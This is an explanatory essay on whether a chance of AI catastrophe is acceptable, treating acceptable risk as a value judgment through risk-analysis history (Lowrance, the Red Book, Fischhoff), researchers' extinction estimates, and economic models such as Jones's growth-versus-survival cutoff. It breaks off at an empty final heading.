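# Acceptable risk as a value judgment: who may decide whether a chance of AI catastrophe is worth taking

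## Estimating a risk and deciding whether to bear it

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The statement, quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that development would go ahead "safely and controllably" and the project also had "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the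 early signatories. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The two conditions for lifting the ban correspond to two tasks. One is to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and the other is to decide whether the possible benefits of superintelligence are worth that risk. The signatories look to scientists for the estimate and to the public for the decision, and neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough on its own to lift the ban. They don't specify how to measure public buy-in, though opinion polls are one candidate, or explain why the public's agreement should count on so technical a subject. An argument from the study of risk, about fifty years old, offers a reason. Estimating a risk takes expertise, but deciding whether to accept it is a value judgment, and expertise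 about the odds gives nobody special standing to make that judgment.

### Risk, risk estimates and acceptable risk

"Risk" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter of a 1989 report on risk communication, uses "hazard" for anything with the potential to do harm. A risk attaches a probability to each level of harm the hazard could produce, so a risk estimate covers both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. An area hit by a severe hurricane once in 200 years faces the same hazard as an area hit once every 20 years, but a tenth of the risk.

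Analysts often multiply the two parts to get a single number. *Against the De Minimis Principle*, a paper about which risks a decision-maker may simply ignore, defines risk as probability times severity. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.001 times a world population of just over eight billion. The product is convenient but loses information. A one-in-a-thousand chance that everybody dies and the certain death of eight million people give about the same product, but many people would not consider them equally bad. The 1989 chapter makes a milder version of this objection, that a single summary figure can be unsatisfying to people who want to weigh different kinds of death and injury separately.

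An acceptable risk is one that someone judges worth bearing, given the benefits and the alternatives. Even a very likely harm can meet that definition. *Against the De Minimis Principle* gives the example of a patient who accepts a medicine with a very high risk of side effects because the expected benefit is large enough. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a review of research on how people respond to hazards, treats acceptance as the judgment that an exposure is justified enough to live with, permit or support. Tolerance is weaker, and covers people who put up with a risk they do not endorse. A public can tolerate a technology for years without endorsing it, so tolerance alone may not amount to "strong public buy-in".

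Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that 80 in 100 people who have a back operation get lasting relief from pain, and 2 in 100 lose some of the use of a leg. The patients have the same scan and the same pain, and both believe the figures. One wants above all to sleep through the night again, and books the operation. The other goes climbing every weekend despite the pain, could not bear to give up climbing, and declines. Neither has made a medical mistake. A better study might change the 2 to a 4, and the surgeon should then correct the figure, but no study of backs could show that climbing matters less than sleep. If the climber lost interest in climbing, the same odds might lead to a different decision.

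The example also shows why a percentage on its own is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. According to the 1989 chapter, people "never choose between risks" but between options, each with its own risks and benefits. The climber is comparing surgery with going on as before, and a new operation that spared the leg would make the old 2 in 100 risk seem not worth taking. The chapter uses the example of drinking water. Chlorine kills the organisms that cause typhoid, but it also reacts to form chloroform and other carcinogens. Experts agree that these cause fewer deaths than typhoid once did. The chapter leaves open whether that settles the matter, because typhoid is acute and treatable while cancer is chronic, and because there are other ways to prevent typhoid, with hazards that scientists poorly understood at the time. Similarly, people might judge a 10% chance of AI catastrophe differently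 if the alternative were waiting ten years than if it were a less careful rival building the same system.

### Where the distinction comes from

William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), written under the auspices of the US National Academy of Sciences, is the classic statement of the distinction between measuring risk and judging it. The book gives each task its own chapter, "Measuring risk" and "Judging safety". Harold L. Davis recommended it to physicists that September in *Public safety*, an editorial in the American Institute of Physics's magazine *Physics Today*. He wrote that scientists and engineers "can only measure or estimate risk". Once they have made the risks known, "the public or its representatives" must decide whether a product or a course of action is safe, which for Davis means deciding whether its risks are acceptable. Davis also held that only people with technical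 training can estimate the risks definitively, and that they have a duty to correct newspapers that get them wrong.

So on this account, safety is a judgment and cannot be measured. Engineers still use the word this way. ISO Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, notes that the guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. (British regulators define "tolerable" more narrowly.) The first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence requires a scientific consensus that development will go ahead "safely", but scientists could agree that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand and still disagree about whether that is safe. Read strictly, this seemingly scientific condition depends on a limit that science does not supply. The statement's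 two conditions match the two tasks of estimating a risk and deciding whether to bear it only if "safely" means something like "with a risk below a level that somebody else has set".

The distinction became official vocabulary in the United States in 1983, when the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which specialists call the Red Book. Decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde and asbestos had come under attack, and Congress wanted a study of how federal agencies assess such hazards. The Food and Drug Administration paid for it. The opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, defines risk assessment as characterising the harm that an exposure could do to people's health. For a suspected carcinogen, assessors ask whether the substance causes cancer, how the incidence rises with the dose, how much of it people take in, and how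 many cases to expect as a result. Risk management means comparing the possible regulatory responses and choosing one. The committee wrote that this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments", for instance about whether a risk is acceptable and whether controlling it is worth the expense.

The Red Book distinguished risk assessment from risk management but did not recommend giving them to separate organisations. The committee considered proposals to move risk assessment elsewhere and recommended "no radical changes", because the basic problem was missing data, which reorganisation would not supply. It left risk management to regulatory agencies acting under mandates from the legislature, so citizens take part only indirectly. According to Times Higher Education's *Welcome pointer for the politics of danger*, the US government, and William Ruckelshaus of the Environmental Protection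 Agency in particular, hoped that people would think better of government if scientists appeared only to advise and not to decide. It is unclear how fully the two can be separated, since the National Academies' own 1996 revision of the scheme found that judgments enter at each step.

Physicists ran into the same boundary in a case closer to AI catastrophe. Wit Busza and three colleagues had calculated an upper limit on the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth, and had described their limits as comfortable. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), in a revised version they lowered the limit tenfold, to one in 100,000 for the model in question, removed the word "comfortable", and said they would not attempt to define acceptable risk. They had reason to remove the word, because with about six billion people then alive, a chance of one in 100,000 meant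 60,000 expected deaths, and particle physics cannot settle whether anyone should be comfortable with that.

The literature on managing risks from frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, has adopted the same division between estimating a risk and deciding whether to bear it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk in terms of the severity and likelihood of harm, and treats setting acceptance criteria as a separate step, in which someone has to say how much risk is acceptable and on what basis.

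### Estimates without a limit

In the autumn of 2026 several prominent people estimated the chance that AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years. The figure made headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considered current risks low, and presents the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". This condition matters because a 10% chance without safeguards is compatible with a much lower chance overall, whereas a flat 10% already takes into account whatever safeguards people are likely to adopt. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*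 also quotes Hubinger's reassurance that the company is "trying its best", but a company can try its best and still impose a danger that nobody should accept.

Hubinger was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", a phrase Chivers (2026) quoted in the headline *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon judged the risk unacceptable without giving a probability, while Hubinger gave a probability without saying whether the risk was acceptable. The two could agree about the odds and still disagree about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

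Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a higher estimate in a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), putting the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was "not claiming precision" and based the figure on how many basic disputes about AI remain open, which Irving does not expect to be resolved in time. The essay calls for a pause in AI development, but that conclusion also requires a premise about how large a chance of extinction is worth taking for the benefits of AI. Nearly everyone will assume without noticing that 50% is too high, but people would start to argue if the estimate were 1% or 0.1%. The 50% estimate doesn't establish how low the chance would have to be before a pause was no longer justified.

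Gowers reports in a post that a 30% chance of extinction within five years "is not an extreme position" in some circles, but declines to endorse any figure. Gowers then turns to duty, asking whether someone who believed the 30% figure could look a one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

None of these numbers is a limit on acceptable risk. A reader who fully accepted Hubinger's estimate would still not know whether Anthropic should carry on. The limit a person sets also affects how much the disagreement over the estimates matters. Someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of extinction doesn't need to know whether the chance is 10% or 50%, because both are far too high, but someone whose limit is 20% would need to know which it is to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

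### The argument in four steps

The case for giving the decision to the public runs as follows.

1. Estimating how likely a harm is, and deciding whether to bear that likelihood for the sake of a benefit, are distinct tasks.
2. Accepting a risk requires value judgments, for instance about how bad the harm would be, what the benefit is worth, and who may fairly bear the danger.
3. Knowing the odds gives a person no authority over those values.
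4. That authority belongs to the people exposed to the risk, or to their representatives.

Davis's 1976 editorial makes nearly the whole argument. The Red Book supports steps 1 and 2 but assigns the decision to agencies, so anyone who cites it in support of public control over AI is crediting the committee with a proposal it did not make.

Some steps are less secure than others. Step 1 requires that the two tasks can be separated in practice. If the people who estimate a risk cannot avoid making value judgments, they partly decide what is acceptable before the public hears their estimate. Step 3 seems obvious in the surgeon's office, although a surgeon who has watched hundreds of patients live with a weak leg may know something patients do not about how bad it is.

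Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Even if experts lack authority over the values, the decision could belong to others, such as the company that builds the system or the government of the country where it operates. To assign it to the people exposed, the argument also needs the claim that those who would suffer the harm are entitled to a say in whether to take the risk. Giving them that say looks easy in the surgical case because each patient decides about one body, so patients who disagree can each have their way. But an AI catastrophe would reach everyone, including people who would have refused the risk, and there is only one decision to make. The argument's only provision for this difficulty is the phrase "or their representatives".

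The four steps do not favour caution either. A public that heard Hubinger's 10% estimate, believed it and voted to go ahead would satisfy them as fully as one that voted to stop.

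## Three methods for settling what risk is acceptable

Even if the people exposed to a risk are entitled to decide whether to bear it, they still need a way to decide. Around 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was trying to set an overall level of safety for nuclear power plants, and it commissioned a study of the available methods. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980; published as the book *Acceptable Risk* in 1981) sorted them into three groups. Technical experts can use their professional judgment. Analysts can infer a standard from the risks that society has put up with in the past, a method called bootstrapping. Or they can use formal analysis, listing the options and adding up the advantages and drawbacks of each. All three methods involve value judgments, which are often unstated.

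### Accepting an option

Fischhoff and colleagues, like the 1989 chapter on risk communication, start from the idea that people accept options, never risks in isolation. In a later paper, also called *Acceptable risk* (1994), Baruch Fischhoff adds that even one person has no fixed limit on the risk they will accept. The same driver might take a bigger risk to overtake a slow car, or a smaller one by waiting until well after the bars have closed to drive home.

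The most acceptable option isn't necessarily the safest. Choosing an option also doesn't mean approving of its risk, since a person can pick the least bad option and still think the danger outrageous.

A court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, required the US Environmental Protection Agency to determine an acceptable risk for a category of polluters. According to *Acceptable risk*, the agency surveyed the health risks that people face and the standards that other institutions use, and found no level that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff suggests avoiding the phrase "acceptable level of risk." The paper says people keep looking for such a level because a fixed limit would give designers a clear target, let technical staff check compliance without making ethical decisions case by case, and let the public see how well regulators were protecting it. A fixed limit can serve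 these purposes if the options it governs resemble the ones it was designed for.

Fischhoff and colleagues identify five difficulties in decisions of this kind. It is hard to define the problem, including which options to compare. People disagree about the facts. They are often unsure of their own values, especially on questions they have never had to consider. Both the operators of a technology and the experts who assess it make mistakes. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether a decision was good, because a reckless gamble can turn out well.

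Kunreuther's (1982) case studies in *Risk* show some of these difficulties. When companies wanted to build terminals for liquefied natural gas, some assessors called a site acceptable if the chance of a catastrophic accident fell below a critical level. Others worked out the worst case and paid little attention to how likely it was. Both groups could have agreed on every fact about the terminal and still reached opposite conclusions. Another case concerned power mowers, whose blades injured about 75,000 Americans a year. A proposed safety standard would have added $35 to the price of a mower. Warnings were cheaper, but their value depended on whether people who believed that nothing could happen to them would heed them.

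### Professional judgment

Suppose an engineer designing a dam has to decide how large a flood its spillway should carry. A spillway built for the worst flood in 1,000 years is cheaper than one built for the worst flood in 10,000 years, but it leaves the people downstream in more danger. The engineer chooses a design based on training, experience, the profession's codes and the client's budget. That choice implies some exchange rate between money and lives, though the engineer may never have thought of it in those terms.

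Relying on expert judgment is quick, and it uses knowledge that experts may find hard to put into words. It can also handle an unusual site that general rules don't cover. But engineers make a value judgment when they treat the customary margin of safety as a technical fact. Customary margins are old compromises between safety and expense, and the engineers who set them may have been thinking of a poorer country or a less populated valley. Professional training also narrows the options experts consider, so a dam engineer who is asked about floods will probably think of dams before thinking of moving the houses.

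Experts could try to correct for this by asking themselves what the public would want. *Acceptable risk* gives several reasons to distrust their answers. Risk professionals disagree about what the public wants, have only irregular contact with the public, and live differently from most people. They can also mistake what they would like people to want for what people do want. Fischhoff makes similar criticisms of elected representatives and public interest advocates. These criticisms are a problem for the four-step argument, which relies on "the public or its representatives" as if the two were interchangeable.

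### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping uses past behaviour to set a standard for new decisions. The reasoning is that if people have lived with a certain level of danger from cars or power stations for decades, they must find it acceptable, and a new technology that offers similar benefits at similar risk should be acceptable too. Analysts can apply this reasoning loosely, by comparing a new risk with a table of familiar ones, or try to derive a mathematical rule.

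In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to derive a rule for acceptable risk. He assumed that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction. He used American accident statistics to estimate the risk of death per hour of various activities, and compared it with the benefit in dollars per person. For activities that people choose freely, such as skiing, he measured the benefit by what they spent on them. For electric power, he estimated how much national income would fall without it.

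*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists the three results that became well known. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk people accepted seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous. People also seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of death from disease. If these results held, a regulator could estimate the benefit of a new technology and set the permitted death rate at the level people accept for involuntary risks with the same benefit.

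The results did not hold up when Otway and Cohen reanalyzed the same data. Starr had drawn part of the evidence for the third-power rule from miners, whose wages rose with their accident rates. But most of a miner's wage, they pointed out, pays for the work and only some of it for the danger. When they subtracted $2 an hour as the basic wage, risk rose in proportion to the remaining pay rather than to its cube. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than small ones while having fewer accidents, so danger could not be the only influence on wages.

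Otway and Cohen then fitted new lines to the other activities. In the best fit for voluntary risks, risk rose as the 1.8 power of benefit. The involuntary group had only four data points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because nobody could identify their benefit. Without that point, the best fit was about the sixth power. Lines with such different slopes must cross, so no fixed ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risks. With powers of 1.8 and 6, a thousandfold gap at one level of benefit would close once the benefit was about five times larger. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative. They didn't trust their own curves either, since moving a single point could change them drastically.

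The inputs were just as unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave at most about $100. Under the third-power rule, this tenfold difference would reduce the acceptable risk from electricity by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had properly qualified his results, and they mainly criticised people who had begun to treat those results as laws of behaviour.

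The main objection, which better statistics would not remove, is that people can put up with a risk without consenting to it. They may not have known about the danger, may have underestimated it, or may have disliked it but had no way to object or no energy left to try. *Acceptable risk* compares two people who live beside the same factory: a middle-aged worker who chose the house because it was cheap and close to the job, and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory opened. Both show up in the statistics as tolerating the risk. Fischhoff writes that using involuntary exposure as a standard means "enshrining the injustices of the past in prescriptions for the future".

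Starr saw part of this problem, and warned that the influence of authorities or dogma could distort public acceptance of involuntary risks. He also applied the method to the Vietnam War and found that the risk of death, averaged over the whole population, was close to that from disease, but for Americans of military age it was about ten times their normal death rate. Many of them had been drafted, so it would be odd to infer from their deaths what risk they found acceptable.

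Past choices can still provide some evidence about values. *Acceptable risk* gives most weight to decisions that people made with good information, time to think and no coercion, and suggests asking them whether they would choose the same again. But then the evidence comes much more from how well the choice was made and what people now think of it than from accident statistics.

### Formal analysis

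Formal analysis makes the trade-off explicit. Analysts list the options, estimate the consequences of each and how likely they are, put a value on every consequence, and add up the results to rank the options. In cost-benefit analysis, they express the values in money, often inferring them from markets. In decision analysis, they ask the decision-maker how much each consequence matters.

Suppose a region has two ways to dispose of its hazardous waste. Plan A costs $100 million and would cause an estimated 10 deaths, spread among the million people who produce the waste. Plan B costs $150 million and would cause 5 deaths, all in a village of 1,000 people who produce none of it. Analysts add each plan's cost to the value they place on the deaths it would cause.

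| Value judgment | Total for plan A | Total for plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each death counts as $5 million | $150 million | $175 million | A |
| Each death counts as $12 million | $220 million | $210 million | B |
| Each death counts as $12 million, or $18 million in the village | $220 million | $240 million | A |

The estimates of cost and deaths are the same in every row. Plan B saves five lives for an extra $50 million, so it is the better choice if avoiding a death is worth more than $10 million. But each villager would face a 1 in 200 chance of being killed by other people's waste, compared with 1 in 100,000 for each resident under plan A. Anyone who thinks this unfair may give the villagers' deaths more weight. If avoiding a death is normally worth $12 million, giving theirs 17% more weight is enough to make plan A the better choice again. Treating all deaths alike,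 as the second row does, is also a value judgment, because it assumes that the unfairness doesn't matter.

Kunreuther makes the same point about real policies. Doing nothing about cigarettes favours smokers and the tobacco industry, a ban has the opposite effect, and taxes fall in between, so how the policies rank depends on how much weight each group gets. Generous disaster relief looks better to someone who thinks people in hazard-prone areas deserve special help than to someone who holds them responsible for their own recovery.

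Economists often defend simple addition by arguing that an option is acceptable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do so. *Acceptable risk* objects that the losers may never have heard of this principle and may have good reason to doubt that they will be among the winners next time. In the example, the village could lose five people under plan B and receive nothing, even if the calculation showed the region as a whole was better off.

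### Judging the methods

Fischhoff and colleagues set out seven criteria for a good method. It should be comprehensive, logically sound, practical, open to evaluation, politically acceptable, compatible with existing institutions and conducive to learning. They concluded that none of the three methods met all seven criteria or was sufficient alone.

Professional judgment is practical and fits the way institutions already work, but outsiders find it hard to check. Bootstrapping has the weakest logic, because it infers what people ought to accept from what they have endured. Anyone who can read a formal analysis can see its assumptions, but few people may be able to, and the analysts may leave out whatever they cannot measure. Combining the methods helps where they fail in different ways. An engineer can notice that an analyst has omitted an option, and an analyst can work out what an engineer's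 habits imply about the value of a life.

The study also concluded that choosing a method is a political decision, because each tends to favour certain interests and answers. Professional judgment gives power to the profession and its clients, bootstrapping favours whatever balance already exists, and formal analysis favours people who can afford analysts. A government could therefore leave the final decision to the public and still determine much of the outcome by choosing the method used to prepare that decision.

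### A standard based on the people exposed

Fourteen years later, Fischhoff's *Acceptable risk* defined a technology as acceptable to society if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. Plan B would fail this test because the villagers bear a serious risk and gain nothing. It could pass if the region made the plan safer or offered the villagers enough in return. Plan A would pass only if the benefits outweighed the risk for each of the million residents.

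Fischhoff rejects the most obvious way to apply the definition, which is to ask everyone. There are too many technologies, and their effects are too complicated, for people to form a considered view on each. Anyone who knew that a project depended on their consent could also demand far more than they would normally want for bearing the risk. Some people would refuse almost any risk, while others hardly care about their own safety. Fischhoff concludes that the procedure can serve the people but can't be carried out by them "in this fully democratic sense".

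Fischhoff proposes that a random sample of citizens work out general rules about which trade-offs are acceptable, with as much time and help as they need. He compares them to a jury and would rather question a few people thoroughly than many people briefly. The rules would reflect the values of people with "reasonable" attitudes to risk. Someone who risked malnutrition to avoid traces of pesticide would not count as reasonable, nor would someone who routinely passed up free ways of staying safe. Scientists would then estimate how a particular technology affects different people, and regulators would check the estimates against the rules.

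The rules would have three parts. A screening rule would identify risks so small that people need nothing in return for bearing them. A balancing rule would set how much benefit makes up for a larger risk. Adjustments would cover what the balancing rule leaves out. For example, an agency might demand more compensation in poor communities, so that a company could not choose a site merely because its residents would settle for less. It might also require further safety measures, even for an acceptable technology, if they were cheap enough.

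This is a detailed version of the division of labour in which the public settles the values and experts estimate the risks, but it still leaves important value judgments to officials. Someone has to decide which attitudes are reasonable, and *Acceptable risk* would let the agency decide which considerations count at all. For example, psychologists have found that people want more safety from technologies that are unfamiliar, evoke dread or seem poorly understood by science. An agency could treat dread as a real loss, or decide that people's feelings about a technology should not count against it. Fischhoff does not expect the procedure to end such disputes. In the political process, the result would place an extra burden of proof on supporters of a technology that failed the test and on opponents of one that passed.

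### A harm with no precedent

Dam engineers know how large to build a spillway partly because other dams have failed. AI developers can learn from smaller accidents, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to check their sense of a safe margin against. Before anyone could rely on their professional judgment, developers would need near misses similar enough to the real danger to learn from. They would also need someone else to tell them what margin to aim for, since even a long record of accidents could not settle that.

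Bootstrapping has a more serious problem, because it relies on trial, error and correction, which work only if a society survives its errors. The historical record is also biased, since only a civilisation that has survived every extinction risk it took is left to compile it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that the odds were good, and it does not show that people agreed to take the risks. The method would need a past case in which well-informed people took a comparable risk and could have refused it. Nuclear deterrence is perhaps the closest precedent, but a few governments took that risk on behalf of everyone else.

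A formal analysis needs both a probability and a value for the loss, and the usual way of valuing deaths does not work for a catastrophe this large. Suppose workers accept an extra $50 for a job that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Analysts would divide the $50 by the added risk and value each expected death at $5 million. The same arithmetic implies that a worker would accept a 10% chance of death for $500,000, which many people would refuse. Multiplying $5 million by eight billion people gives $40 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. That sum leaves out later generations and treats the end of humanity as only a very large number of separate deaths. Economic models of AI extinction risk instead make explicit assumptions about how much people value longer and richer lives, and the acceptable risk changes greatly with those assumptions.

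Fischhoff's standard does not depend on precedent in the same way, since a panel of citizens could consider a danger that has never occurred. The standard is hard to meet because it requires that everyone benefit on balance. *Acceptable risk* suggests starting with the people who bear the greatest risk or receive the least benefit. Extinction would kill everyone, so the person to start with is whoever stands to gain least from AI, perhaps a subsistence farmer who will never own shares in an AI company. Any compensation would have to reach the farmer beforehand, because nobody could pay it after the catastrophe.

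The standard also has to state how confident regulators must be that the benefits outweigh the risks, and *Acceptable risk* gives 95% as an example. If a panel decided that the benefits of superintelligence would justify at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, regulators would then need to be 95% sure that the chance was lower than that. Hubinger puts the chance above 10% and Irving puts it at about 50%, so regulators could hardly be that sure. Superintelligence would fail the test until someone produced strong evidence that both estimates were far too high.

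## How values change the level of catastrophic risk judged acceptable

A citizens' panel of the kind Fischhoff proposed might limit the risk of extinction to 1 in 1,000, but it could also choose 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. Its members could agree on how fast the economy would grow, how many diseases AI would cure and how likely it was to kill everyone. Their limits could still differ by a factor of more than 100,000, because they disagree about what a richer or longer life is worth and how bad it would be for humanity to end.

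### The Faust parameter

In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Should GPT exist?*, which defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His examples include the quantum theory of gravity and what came before the Big Bang. He wrote that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 1 in 50. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive today, that probability would mean about 160 million expected deaths.

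Some readers mistook the 2% risk that Aaronson would accept for his estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. He corrected them in a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, and estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. That estimate was also about 2%, by coincidence. A reader of the first post had already argued that nobody could reasonably put the chance of catastrophe below about 30%, far above what Aaronson would accept.

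The Faust parameter covers only one benefit, knowledge. The extinction-risk cutoff is a more general term for the highest probability of human extinction at which going ahead is still worthwhile under a given set of values. Aaronson found his figure by introspection, but economists and philosophers have tried to calculate cutoffs from explicit assumptions about what people value.

### Jones's rule for trading growth against survival

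In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines that people can run a powerful AI for as long as they choose. While it runs, consumption per person grows quickly, but each year there is a small chance that everyone dies. Jones asks when people should switch it off. To simplify the mathematics, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, that consumption stays constant afterwards, and that being dead has a value of zero.

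Let g be the annual growth rate, δ the annual chance of extinction, and u(c) how good a year of life is for a person who consumes an amount c. After T years of using AI, the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT), and consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). The expected value of the gamble is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c).

Running the AI a little longer raises consumption at the rate g. This improves a year of life by g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of that life at risk, at a cost of δ × u(c). The AI should run until the gain and the cost are equal:

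u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones takes $250,000 as a typical American value for a year of life, based on valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. By Jones's equation, the AI should then run until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

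How long that takes depends on what economists call gamma, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose a year of life at today's American standard counts as 6 units. With a gamma of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.7 units. With a gamma of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 units, the next adds 0.25, and the total can never exceed 7. A gamma of 3 lowers that ceiling to 6.5. Someone with a high gamma thinks that a comfortable person already has most of the benefit money can bring and should be slow to risk it.

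With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, Jones gets these results:

| Gamma | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The last column gives the risk at the best moment to stop, which is slightly different from the highest risk a person would accept. Someone with a gamma of 1 who had to take or leave the whole 55-fold gain in a single gamble would accept a risk of up to 40%, because a 60% chance of a life worth 10 units has the same expected value as a certain life worth 6.

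The facts matter as much as gamma. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody in the table would run the AI at all. With 10% growth, this happens once the annual risk exceeds about 1.7%. Two people with identical values and a gamma of 1 could therefore disagree completely. One, who thinks the annual risk is 1%, would recommend a one-in-three gamble, while the other, who thinks it is 2%, would recommend an immediate shutdown.

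Jones also points out that rich and poor people should accept different levels of risk. If gamma is 2 and AI raises everybody's consumption at the same rate, an American who consumes half the national average would accept a total risk of about 11%, compared with 4% for the average American. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept none, because a year of their life is already worth 13 years of their own consumption, above the limit of 10. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Jones's Stanford institute, SIEPR, quotes his worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

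The formula does not work for very poor people. With a gamma of 2, it assigns a negative value to the life of anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and want to go on living. Jones's numbers therefore do not make sense for the subsistence farmer who stands to gain least from AI.

### When AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model involves a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time risk that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The cutoff for acceptable risk is the level at which the expected value of adopting AI equals the value of never adopting it.

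Jones varies two of AI's benefits. AI may raise growth to 10% or, in the most extreme case, make consumption unlimited immediately, which he calls a singularity. It may also halve the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
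| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a gamma of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk because of the ceiling of 7 units. Moving from 6 units to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver part of that improvement without any danger, and accounting for this halves the cutoff to 7.1%.

The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer life. A person loses the same thing whether cancer or AI kills them, so a lower death rate directly offsets extinction risk. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the cutoff for a gamma of 2 would still be about 26%. Longer life therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise from 4.9% to 29%.

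The result assumes that the second hundred years of a life are as good as the first, and that adding years to lives is worth the same as preventing an equal loss of years. It also depends on the population continuing to grow because fewer people die. Jones checks this last point with a simpler case in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange.

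Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the cutoff. With a gamma of 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate. As the discount rate approaches zero, the cutoff does too, because an endless future is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, since every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. The second result assumes that a world which refuses AI now will never find another way to reduce its death rate.

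Jones published the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In later lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he summarises its findings as an acceptable risk of 33% for a gamma of 1, "2% or less" for a gamma of 2 or 3, and 25% even for a gamma of 3 if AI halves mortality. The 2023 working paper shows the same pattern, but gave 4% and 4.9% for a gamma of 2. Jones doesn't treat any of these figures as an answer to whether society should shut AI down.

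His planner treats a certainty that 10% of people die and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, because each person has the same risk of dying. Many people think the second is worse, and he acknowledges that including their view could lower the cutoffs.

### What else the world could do

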